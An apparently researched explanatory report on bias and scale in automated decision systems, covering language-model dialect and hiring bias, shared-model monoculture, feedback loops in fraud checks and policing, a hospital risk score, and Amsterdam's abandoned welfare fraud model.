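Chatbots and image generators learn from much of the same text and pictures, so they could pick up the same associations. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested five language models, the newest being GPT-4. They gave the models social media posts in standard American English and in African American English, a dialect in which "she be working" means she usually works. Some of the posts had the same meaning in both dialects. They then asked the models about the writers without mentioning race.

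The models described speakers of African American English with more negative adjectives and assigned them less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7 percent of these speakers and 62.1 percent of speakers of standard English. No real court would decide a case this way, but the test isolates the effect of dialect. When Hofmann and colleagues asked directly about Black people, the newer models were much more positive. Training on human feedback had reduced the open prejudice without removing the hidden prejudice, which fits Noble's suspicion that companies fix the faults people can see.

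*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan, 2025) found that online pictures and videos show women as younger than men across occupations. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to write CVs, it made the women younger and less experienced than the men. When it judged applicants, it rated older men highest.

Other tests of hiring have found the opposite bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had several of that year's leading models screen CVs that differed only in signs of race and gender. With simple instructions and a warning against discrimination, the models treated the groups about equally. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the best candidates, the models favoured Black applicants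 over white ones and women over men, with differences of up to 12 percent in interview rates.

Image generators have overcorrected more visibly. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini model from making pictures of people after it had shown Black and Asian soldiers in Second World War German uniforms. Google said it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong.

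Companies have released newer models since all of these tests, and the old results are a poor guide to how those models behave, because the direction of the bias has depended on the model, the task and even the wording of the instructions. The AI summaries that Google now places above many search results need separate tests, because an auditor has to judge their wording, which can change from one request to the next, rather than count faces or links.

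## How does scale magnify the harm?

A fault in a state's eligibility software can affect every family that applies, while a prejudiced caseworker can mistreat only the families assigned to her. Similarly, a demeaning page of search results does more damage when most people use the same search engine, because more people see it.

In *The Digital Poorhouse*, an extract from her book in Harper's Magazine, Eubanks (2018) writes that forty years earlier people made nearly all the decisions about who got a job, a mortgage, insurance or a public service, and that Americans have since ceded much of that power to machines. A reviewer for Inside Higher Ed adds that the digital poorhouse is nearly invisible, persistent and isolating. Eubanks writes that the county poorhouse also kept unemployed workers out of sight. But townspeople knew where it stood, while few people could say which scores and databases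 their county uses. Isolation also makes faults harder to notice, because someone who gets a refusal letter at home may never learn that thousands of others got the same one.

Scale does harm in several ways, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Courts and official reviews have counted mass errors in deployed systems, and researchers have measured how often such systems reject the same people. The evidence on feedback loops and scarcity comes almost entirely from mathematical models and simulations.

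### One error rate, many cases

Suppose 100,000 people who still qualify for a benefit come up for renewal in a year, and the state wrongly refuses 5 percent of them, or 5,000 people. If a tenth of them appeal and 80 percent of those win, 400 get their benefits back and 4,600 do not. Ernest Davis, who reviewed Eubanks's book for SIAM News (2018), puts Indiana's rate of wrongful denials before automation at 1.5 percent, at which the state would have refused 1,500 people.

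Software magnifies harm by letting an agency add cases cheaply and quickly. Volume alone is no argument against it, since two hundred caseworkers with 500 clients each would also wrong 5,000 people at the same 5 percent error rate. Robodebt multiplied the agency's interventions up to fiftyfold, using a method that was already faulty. The faster an agency processes cases, the more people a fault harms before anyone notices it. If the first appeals in the example take three months to succeed, the state will meanwhile have processed another 25,000 renewals and wrongly refused another 1,250 people.

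Appeals can also mislead managers. If they count only successful appeals, they will find 400 mistakes in 100,000 cases and put the error rate at 0.4 percent instead of 5 percent.

### The same people, refused everywhere

Now suppose people can apply to five offices, each of which wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in ten. If the offices make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject the same qualified applicant is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use one model and get the same answer from it, the chance is 1 in 10. The table applies these rates to 100,000 qualified applicants.

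| Wrongful rejections per person | People, if the offices err independently | People, if all five use one model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59,049 | 90,000 |
| 1 | 32,805 | 0 |
| 2 | 7,290 | 0 |
| 3 | 810 | 0 |
| 4 | 45 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 10,000 |
| **Total rejections** | **50,000** | **50,000** |

The offices make 50,000 mistakes either way. With the shared model, more people escape rejection altogether, but 10,000 have nowhere left to apply.

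Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, explain why that concentration is wrong. They imagine a manager who interviews only candidates wearing purple shoelaces. The rule is silly, but in their view it doesn't wrong the people it excludes, who can try the next employer. If one system replaces thousands of managers, its silly rules apply everywhere, and a person can lose access to a whole field of work for no good reason. The usual fairness measures may not reveal this, because a system can make mistakes equally often for each race and sex while failing the same individuals every time.

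Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that uniform decisions don't reduce the number of jobs. If three people compete for two jobs, one will end up without work whether or not the employers share a ranking algorithm, although sharing one affects who that is. When the rankings are random, each candidate has a one in three chance of missing out either way.

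This reply fits supportive housing in Los Angeles, where the number of homes is fixed, but not food stamps or Medicaid. Those programmes have no fixed number of places, so each wrongful refusal leaves one more person without help. But the five offices don't fit those programmes well either, because a poor family has only one state welfare agency to apply to. Uniformity hurts such a family in other ways. Indiana ran three benefits through one system, so one lost document could endanger all three. And if a family applies again, the same software will process its application, though the caseworker may be different.

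Employers can also lose when they use the same ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. With a shared ranking, the second firm gets the runner-up, but with separate rankings it gets its own first choice unless the other firm has already hired that person. The second firm does better with an equally accurate ranking of its own because, when two such rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice of each is on average better than its second.

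Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, two firms that share an algorithm can make worse hires overall, even when the algorithm is more accurate than either firm's own judgement. Each firm would still choose the algorithm, because using it improves that firm's hiring whatever the other firm does. The result depends on the algorithm being only somewhat better than human judgement, because firms that shared a perfect ranking would hire the two best people.

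### Do real systems reject the same people?

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures uniformity by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems erred independently. A ratio of 1 is what chance would produce, and the five offices with one model would score 10,000. In the paper's experiments, models trained on the same data failed the same people more often than separately trained ones. Building different tools on one foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects.

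Those were laboratory tests, but *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. It compared three systems on each of eleven datasets of text, speech or faces. In every dataset, the systems failed on the same items more often than chance would predict. On one set of spoken digits, all three got the same 12.9 percent of recordings wrong, compared with about 2.7 percent expected if their errors had been independent.

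Some of those recordings may have been hard to make out, which would raise the overlap without any shared flaw. People's mistakes overlap too. When Toups and colleagues compared skin doctors with medical models, the doctors' results were more uniform than the models'. But the models' results were more uniform on pictures of darker skin than of lighter skin, while the doctors' uniformity varied little with skin tone.

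Better models don't necessarily help the people whom every system fails. When one of the commercial systems improved, only about 10 percent of its gains were on items that the other two had got wrong, though such items made up 27 percent of what it could have fixed. Language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim and colleagues (2025), reports that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. Errors overlapped more among more accurate models.

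The best evidence about decisions that affected real people comes from hiring. Pymetrics screened job applicants by having them play online games and comparing their play with that of an employer's current staff. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained the company's records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none of them. The figure would have been about 0.02 percent if each position had independently turned down 42 percent of applicants, the average across the whole system.

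Only 522 people made exactly ten applications, so the 4 percent is about 21 people. The result for four applications is more reliable because 35,712 people made that many. The models rejected 10 percent of these people on all four applications, while the same simple calculation gives roughly 3 percent.

Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were, so they can't say how many of these rejections were mistakes. They compare pymetrics with an experiment by Patrick Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American firms. There, the share of applicants whom every firm rejected matched the share expected by chance. But Kline and colleagues made the applications about equally attractive. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers working separately would agree about some of them. The comparison therefore probably overstates how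 much of the agreement comes from using one company's software.

Pymetrics didn't shut anyone out completely either. When the researchers used 495 of its models to score 939 applicants, each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But an applicant needed about 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

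Employers who use language models may agree even more about whom to reject. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models choose between pairs of invented applicants. All ten rejected the same applicant in 5.6 percent of cases before post-training, the stage in which developers teach a raw model to follow instructions, and in 17.3 percent afterwards. That rate ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 percent across groups defined by race, sex and age, mainly because post-training had made the models less favourable to older people.

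Much of the new agreement probably came from the models getting better at matching skills to jobs, which an employer would want. All ten models were also fairly small, and no real employer was involved.

### When checks create their own evidence

Suppose two groups of benefit claimants cheat at the same rate, 10 percent, but an agency has recorded 60 cases in group A and 40 in group B. The agency makes 1,000 checks a year and divides them between the groups in proportion to the recorded cases.

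| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases on record at the start | 60 | 40 |
| Checks in the first year | 600 | 400 |
| Cases found (10% of checks) | 60 | 40 |
| Cases on record after one year | 120 | 80 |
| Cases on record after ten years | 660 | 440 |

The agency will never discover that the groups are alike, because its records always show one and a half times as many cases in group A, and each year's findings appear to confirm this. The gap in recorded cases grows from 20 to 220.

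Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, prove a version of this result for police patrols. They represent the records as an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each of two districts. Each day, a ball is drawn to decide where to send an officer, then put back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added. When crime is equally common in both districts, the long-run mix of colours depends only on the starting mix and chance, so the police can learn nothing about crime from it.

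A small real difference makes things worse. If the rates are 10 and 11 percent, Ensign and colleagues prove that the police will eventually send every patrol to the district with the higher rate. How quickly this happens depends on how the agency uses its records. If the benefit agency starts with equal checks but then bases each year's checks only on the previous year's findings, the ratio of checks between the groups grows by a tenth every year. The group with the slightly higher rate gets 72 percent of the checks after ten years and 99 percent after fifty, although it commits only about 52 percent of the fraud.

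Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with data from Oakland, California. Estimates of drug use suggested sending 56.7 percent of patrols to one of two districts, but the urn model assigned nearly all of them there. Adding crimes that residents had reported reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

The loop is fairly easy to break in theory, because it runs away only when an agency counts what it finds without accounting for how much it searched. Ensign and colleagues discard some of the crimes that officers find in the places they visit most, so that a district doesn't look worse just because officers go there more often. In the benefits example, the agency could divide the number of cases it finds in each group by the number of checks it makes, which gives 10 percent for both. Random checks also help, and Britain's benefits department mixes some in with the requests its model selects.

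Such loops are harder to establish in child welfare. In a passage that SIAM News quotes, Eubanks describes a mother whose neighbours see an investigator at her door and later report her to the hotline. The visit has then led to a new report, which stays on her file. This is plausible, but none of the evaluations of Allegheny County's tool measured how much an investigation raises a family's later scores. They compared how often staff investigated different groups.

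### Thick files and long memories

In *Automating Inequality*, Eubanks compares the digital poorhouse to a spider web whose strands "reach back into history and forward into the future". She says the web gets denser further down the income scale.

Suppose that 10 percent of parents have a drinking problem, whatever their income. A county's records include 80 percent of the problem drinkers who use public clinics, but 20 percent of those who pay for private treatment. For every 1,000 parents in each group, the records include 80 problem drinkers from the public-clinic group and 20 from the private-treatment group. A model that relies on these records will flag four times as many parents from the public-clinic group.

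None of those flags is false, but the public patients get scrutiny that the private patients escape, and the county overlooks 80 private patients whose children may need help. Once the model also counts use of a public clinic as a warning sign, it will produce false positives by raising the scores of patients who have no drinking problem.

The unevenness itself is real, as Allegheny County's housing scores showed, but in a queue for help a thick file can be an advantage.

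A file can also outlast the event that created it. Davis notes that a finding of child neglect permanently bars a parent from any job that involves contact with children. If the children later become parents, they start with a higher risk score, because the model counts a troubled childhood as a sign of risk. Eubanks gives the example of a homeless person who gets a ticket for sleeping in a park. If they can't pay the fine, they may end up with an arrest warrant, which gives the police a reason to search the databases for them.

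Linking records gives a wrong entry more chances to do harm because more people consult it. If the entry changes one decision in ten, the chance that it has changed at least one is 10 percent after one decision and 65 percent after ten. The one-in-ten rate is invented, and the cases Davis and Eubanks describe can't show how often old records change decisions. Pymetrics provides a small example from a working system. It reused each applicant's game results for later applications until they expired after 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone for most of a year.

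### The Accuracy Trap

Many agencies, like the housing services in Los Angeles, do not have enough resources for everyone who needs help. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026) argue in *The Accuracy Trap* that when resources are scarce, a more accurate score can widen the gap between groups.

Their model has two groups whose average risk differs by an amount Δ. An agency sees only a score, which tracks true risk with an accuracy of ρ, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (perfect). It selects everyone whose score is above a cut-off t, which rises as places become scarcer. D is one group's chance of selection divided by the other's. When places are very scarce, D grows in proportion to an exponential:

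D ∝ exp(t × ρ × Δ)

Because the three quantities multiply each other, accuracy matters more when places are scarce. A noisy score puts some people above the cut-off by luck, which is equally likely to help either group. As the score gets more accurate, luck matters less, and fewer people from the group with the lower average pass the cut-off.

Moon and colleagues tested this on American breast cancer records, case notes from a child welfare agency in Toronto, and synthetic data. The table shows the share of each group that a score would select.

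| Places available for | Invented data: higher-risk / lower-risk group | Breast cancer: Black / white patients | Toronto: inner-city / outer-city families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of people | 97.4% / 92.6% | 96.8% / 94.8% | 97.0% / 93.9% |
| 45% of people | 54.8% / 35.2% | 58.7% / 43.1% | 49.7% / 42.9% |
| 5% of people | 7.4% / 2.6% | 8.8% / 4.5% | 9.1% / 3.2% |

The groups have nearly equal chances of selection when places are plentiful, but one group's chance is two to three times the other's when there are places for only 5 percent of people. In the invented data, a much noisier score (ρ = 0.2) would select about 5.5 percent of one group and 4.5 percent of the other.

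The result depends heavily on measuring disparity as the ratio of the groups' selection rates. In percentage points, the gap in the invented data is 4.8 when places are plentiful, 19.6 in the middle row and 4.8 again when places are scarcest. The ratio of the rates at which people miss out is most unequal when places are plentiful, at 7.4 to 2.6 percent. Moon and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that everyone's chances are small under severe scarcity, so a gap in percentage points will look small however unfair the system is. That argument is reasonable for housing, where few people get anything, but less persuasive for a benefit that most applicants receive.

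"Exponential" can also sound more alarming than it should, because the cut-off rises slowly as places disappear. In the same model, halving the places from 5 to 2.5 percent would raise the ratio in the invented data from about 2.9 to 3.3.

The tests use real records, but Moon and colleagues built both risk scores, simulated the selections and added random noise to imitate less accurate scores. The Toronto sample had 583 families, so the bottom row describes about 16 inner-city families and 13 from the outer city. The theory also assumes two groups with bell-shaped risk distributions and equally accurate scores. Moon and colleagues expect real scores to be less accurate for marginalised people because their records are sparser, whereas Eubanks says public services collect more data on them. Both may be right, since a poor person can have few medical records and many welfare records.

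A wider gap isn't always harmful. In the cancer test, the score picked Black patients more often because it predicted that more of them would die within five years, and their death rate from breast cancer was about twice that of white patients. If high scorers got faster treatment, a more accurate score would help the patients in most danger. A wider gap does harm when the difference in scores is false, as it may have been in the old Los Angeles housing survey, or when being selected is a burden, as with an investigation.

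Moon and colleagues suggest putting everyone above a certain score in one band and drawing lots among them. This would narrow the gap, but some people in greater need would lose out to people in less need. They also suggest increasing the supply, which would ease the shortage.

### What scale makes easier

Scale multiplies good decisions as well as bad ones. In the renewals example, a single correction to the software might cut the error rate from 5 to 4 percent, which would spare 1,000 people a wrongful refusal. An agency that relied on 200 caseworkers might have to retrain them all to achieve the same improvement.

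The people harmed by one shared mistake can also be easier to find than those harmed by many separate ones. Once the Australian government had conceded that income averaging was unlawful, it could use its records to identify the debts that depended on that method. No comparable record exists of the claimants whom thousands of caseworkers have misjudged for different reasons. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination is easier to trace when every result comes from one ranking than when results depend on many employers and the order in which they hire.

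Officials in all three places that Eubanks studied told her, in effect, that nobody can see inside a caseworker's head, but data can reveal patterns in what caseworkers decide. In a passage reproduced in Carrigan's *Humans as blackboxes, machines as transparent* (2019), she calls it "deeply troubling" to treat people as unknowable and machines as transparent. A claimant can ask a caseworker for her reasons and argue with them, which is rarely possible with software. But the caseworker's stated reasons may not be her real ones, and nobody can run her judgement again with one fact changed. The pymetrics researchers did something close to that with software when they had hundreds of models score the same applicants, which no group of human recruiters could have done.

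Even with good data, a large system's averages can hide disparities. Under the American guideline, regulators may look more closely if one group's rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a gap too small to raise concern. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, about one in ten fell below the four-fifths threshold for Black applicants, and those positions had received more than a quarter of all applications from Black people. They could check only because pymetrics had agreed to share its records, and they worry that their findings will discourage other companies from doing the same.

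## Does the fault lie in the technology or in the policy behind it?

Ernest Davis called *Automating Inequality* deeply researched and extremely troubling, but it did not convince him that computers had cost poor people benefits or homes. In SIAM News he described Indiana's failure as "almost entirely organizational". The software was only a web form and an ordinary database, and the damage came from replacing caseworkers with call centres. He thought the Los Angeles registry was better than what came before it, and that nobody had clearly shown Allegheny County's tool to be worse than the alternatives.

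Later evidence mostly supports him. In Indiana, Wu and Meyer found that enrolment largely recovered once local offices took back the decisions. In Allegheny County, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the racial gap in investigations narrowed after the county adopted the tool. Los Angeles is a harder case, because its old survey barely predicted who would come to harm. The survey may have improved on a scramble that favoured the most capable applicants while still being bad at finding the most vulnerable.

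Eubanks could accept nearly all of this. In *Let Them Eat Efficiency*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Stephanie Wykstra observes that Eubanks spends little time separating the effects of the technology from those of human decisions. Wykstra thinks Eubanks is probably making a different argument, that new tools can't do much for people in need while the policies stay stingy and punitive. Eubanks calls Indiana's modernisation "a high-tech Trojan horse" for an old-fashioned attempt to cut benefits. The state had not changed who qualified, so opponents had no new rule to fight.

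Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi studied SISFOH, the system Peru uses to decide which households are poor enough for support. According to LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees*, they argue that such systems also change how governments define social problems and whom they consider deserving. If so, officials can't treat the software as a neutral way to carry out a settled policy.

Looking at places where officials changed either the technology or the policy, but not both, partly separates the two. Indiana reorganised the work but kept part of the technology. Australia stopped averaging people's pay but went on recovering overpayments. In the Netherlands, a fairer risk model would not have softened the repayment rule. The main fault was therefore in how Indiana organised the work, in Australia's calculation, and in Dutch law.

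Davis also makes a large concession. He writes that Eubanks's studies give "no reason for confidence and many grounds for skepticism" that the tools' benefits outweigh the harm to poor people through lost privacy, risk of arrest, possible loss of their children, and dehumanisation.

### Are people any better?

A caseworker can be prejudiced without knowing it, so Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) that software should make discrimination easier to prove. An investigator can rerun the program with one fact changed, and can also see exactly what its designers set it to predict and which data they gave it.

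This lets her divide a gap between groups into parts, which nobody can do when the gap comes from a manager's hunches. Some of it may come from a badly chosen target, some from the data, and some from faulty training. The rest reflects disadvantages outside the decision, such as worse schools.

By the same reasoning, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a program may be fairer if its data include people's race. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendation letters for Black students than for equally able white ones. A program without data on race will interpret the letters the same way for everyone. If race is included, the data may show that Black students get better college grades than their letters suggest, and the program can then raise its predictions for them. Discrimination law often discourages using race in this way.

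All of this depends on developers storing the training data and every component of the system, and on outsiders being able to examine and test them. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without rules requiring this, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Few of the agencies in Eubanks's book or in the later scandals would have met these requirements.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

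Sendhil Mullainathan, who wrote that argument with three others, also worked on the study that best supports it. American hospitals use risk scores to choose patients for programmes with extra nurses and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined one widely used score at a large teaching hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The software automatically put forward anyone whose score was in the top 3 percent.

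At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The score predicted patients' costs for the following year about equally well for both groups. But the health system spent roughly $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of illnesses. A model that predicted cost correctly therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were, although it did not use race.

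Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same data, changing only what each one predicted.

| What the model predicts | Black patients in its top 3% | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

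Retraining the model to predict illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group but made its cost forecasts moderately worse. The study's best-known figure, a rise in that share from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. None of the retrained models came close to that increase.

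The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own records of 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

Human oversight did much less. Doctors made the final choice for many patients, and 19.2 percent of those who joined the programme were Black. That share would have been 18.3 percent if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9 percent if the sickest patients at each level of the score had been chosen.

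Even here, the technology is hard to separate from the policy. Hospitals ran the programme partly to save money, so cost was a reasonable target for that purpose, and the company said it had designed the model to predict cost. To fix the model, somebody had to decide that the programme should serve the sickest patients, even if they weren't the most expensive.

It is also unclear whether the repair was ever put into use. The 84 percent figure comes from tests on stored records. Obermeyer and colleagues said they hoped to include the improvement in a future version but did not report that any hospital was using it.

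Successful repairs to biased systems seem to be rare. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) reviews a decade of scandals and finds only a few that fairness work adequately remedied. His examples include a change to how Facebook delivers adverts, Amazon's decision to scrap a CV-screening tool that was biased against women, and a British police force's revision of a risk tool that flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. Scrapping a tool hardly shows that biased software is easy to repair. Companies may also fix faults without telling anyone, so his list may be incomplete. But he thinks none of the known repairs would have happened without public scrutiny or legal pressure.

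### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam set out to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. In 2019 officials began designing Smart Check, a predictive risk model to choose which new welfare applications to investigate. Investigators could demand bank records and visit homes unannounced, and more than half of their investigations of applicants found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while catching more errors. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, which reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw investigated together.

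The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, past benefits and number of addresses. Its designers left out sex, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. They chose a type of model that shows staff which facts produced a score. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register (a public list of government software), one employee would check every flagged application, a second would investigate it and a third would decide.

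The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the plan, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, objected. The city dropped age and several other variables in response. In March 2022 the council still asked the city to stop altogether, arguing that the model was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Better safeguards might not have changed the council's mind. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which even a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in such systems.

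Amsterdam's first model was biased against migrants. The figures below come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
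| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on foreigners by the first three measures and harder on Dutch people by the last. The figures imply that investigators had judged 47 percent of Dutch people's applications and 60 percent of foreigners' applications to be worth investigating. When those rates differ, an imperfect model can't treat both groups equally on every measure. None of the measures can show whether foreigners made more mistakes or investigators judged them more harshly.

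Amsterdam chose to equalise the burden of needless investigations across groups. In training the model, its staff gave less weight to past cases in which a person with a non-Western nationality had deserved investigation, and more weight to those in which such a person had not. On test data, this almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but it widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else.

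In mid-2023 the city ran almost 1,600 real applications through the model. The model flagged more people than the city had intended and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely than foreigners to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22 percent more likely than men.

Lighthouse Reports convincingly explains the extra investigations. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people, so the model's risk estimates were far too high. Raising the threshold for flagging applicants would have fixed that. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If half of 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of all applicants, a 22 percent gap would mean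 about 88 women and 72 men among those wrongly flagged, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found a heavily biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The project had cost about €535,000, and the city had hoped it would save €2.4 million a year.

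Supporters of the pilot think he stopped it too early. Paul de Koning, who managed it, wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing. Loek Berkers, who helped build the model, points out that the city went back to caseworkers who, in its own tests, had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why a model should have to meet a higher standard than caseworkers do.

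Critics draw the opposite lesson. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city, says the city used every tool that experts recommend on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He would prefer software that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but don't claim it. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agrees that the caseworkers discriminate and adds that the council has always said so.

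Berkers and Chen are right that stopping did not make the service fair. According to Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a 2024 draft letter to the council, the city's safeguards for caseworkers include a second person to check each decision and an optional course on working without prejudice. Neither would reveal a pattern across thousands of applications. The city found its caseworkers' bias only because it was building a model and needed something to compare it with, which is good evidence for Kleinberg and colleagues. But the city could have run that comparison without using the model to score applicants.

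### Should officials predict at all?

De Zwart also doubts that a city may judge people by behaviour that nobody can foresee. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument about systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base decisions about that person on the prediction. They would treat every such system as illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids a set of recurring flaws.

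Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and other documents, examined eight uses of prediction in detail, and found the same seven flaws in all eight. This report has already discussed some of them, such as a target that doesn't match the goal, or training data that doesn't resemble the people the model will score. They also argue that people's lives are hard to predict, that models work worse for some groups, that people can't easily contest a score, and that some people will learn to game it.

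The remaining flaw is that no one can decide what to do from a good prediction alone. Suppose a nurse's visits would cut one patient's chance of a hospital stay from 60 to 55 percent and another's from 30 to 10 percent. A hospital that goes by risk scores would send the nurse to the first patient, although the second would gain four times as much. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the hospital programmes are based on the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

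Narayanan, one of the four authors, has since become more sceptical of fairness work too. He argues that even if COMPAS, a score American courts use to predict reoffending, had treated Black and white defendants alike, courts would still be locking people up for what they might do. He thinks many hiring tools cover up the fact that employers don't know how to choose staff, which makes correcting a tool's bias "a bandage for a bandage". He draws partly on Eubanks for the idea that technology is a distraction, but grants that nobody has really tested whether small repairs delay larger reforms.

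Refusing to use predictive scores also has drawbacks. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an estimate from research on bail decisions in New York that better predictions could in principle let judges jail 42 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people, who make up nine-tenths of those in jail, would benefit most. The estimate assumes that judges would follow the predictions, which they may not. But judges who decide without a score are also making predictions, and nobody can check how they make them.

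Officials who wanted to avoid prediction would have to treat everyone alike or choose at random. Until 2007 Amsterdam visited the home of every welfare applicant. If about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent then too, about 97 percent of the visits were to people who had not cheated. Britain's benefits department would need roughly three times as many checks to find the same amount of fraud at random as it finds with its model. In Grimon and Mills's trial in Colorado, fewer children went to hospital with injuries when social workers could see a risk score. If that result holds elsewhere, a county that refuses to use scores will leave some children in danger.

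The Colorado trial is consistent with the position of Wang and colleagues, because they put the burden of proof on the developer and a randomised trial is the kind of proof a developer could offer. But the trial does count against a complete ban. All four researchers have since co-authored *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), which is about connecting predictions to the actions that follow from them.

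### What Eubanks and Noble would do instead

Eubanks proposes that anyone designing a tool for poor people ask whether it would increase their self-determination and whether people would tolerate it if it were aimed at the better-off.

The second question is easier to apply. Narayanan notes that employers use personality games to screen people for jobs in shops and call centres, but rarely use them to screen the psychologists and software engineers who build the games. Few middle-class parents would accept a county using their private therapists' notes to score them. Yet most patients in Obermeyer's study had commercial insurance, and nothing suggests that they minded a score that could get them a nurse. The answer seems to depend more on whether a tool offers help or threatens punishment than on whether it makes predictions.

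The first question is harder when people's interests conflict. A child abuse hotline that respected parents' self-determination as far as possible would leave some children with dangerous parents. In Los Angeles, Monique Talley gained more control over her life when the registry got her an apartment, while Gary Boatwright gave up his private information and got nothing in return.

Neither question specifies who should answer it. Amsterdam's Participation Council effectively answered no to the first, and the city went ahead anyway. Eubanks's test would have changed the outcome only if the council could have vetoed the project, a power few governments would give to the people they investigate. Wykstra has a related complaint about the chapter on Allegheny County: she can't tell whether any improvement would satisfy Eubanks. Eubanks calls the county's tool the best case for predictive modelling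 in child welfare, but told an interviewer that it was also "one of the most dangerous things I've ever seen".

Eubanks's larger remedy is political. In her last chapter, as Russell-Prywata recounts in *Book Review*, she calls for social movements to change how Americans see the poor. She mentions jobs and a basic income only briefly. A basic income would help most in a case like Indiana's, because a universal payment requires no proof of poverty. It would help less in Los Angeles, which would still be short of homes, and even less in Allegheny County, where someone would still have to decide which reports to investigate. It would also be expensive. Public sympathy takes years to build, and officials have to process applications in the meantime.

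Noble wants governments to regulate and break up Google, and she wants the public to have search engines that don't depend on advertising. Breaking up Google would let a girl who found pornography on one search engine try another, but rivals that ranked pages by the same links, words and clicks would probably produce similar results, as Bing did in Gleason and colleagues' audit.

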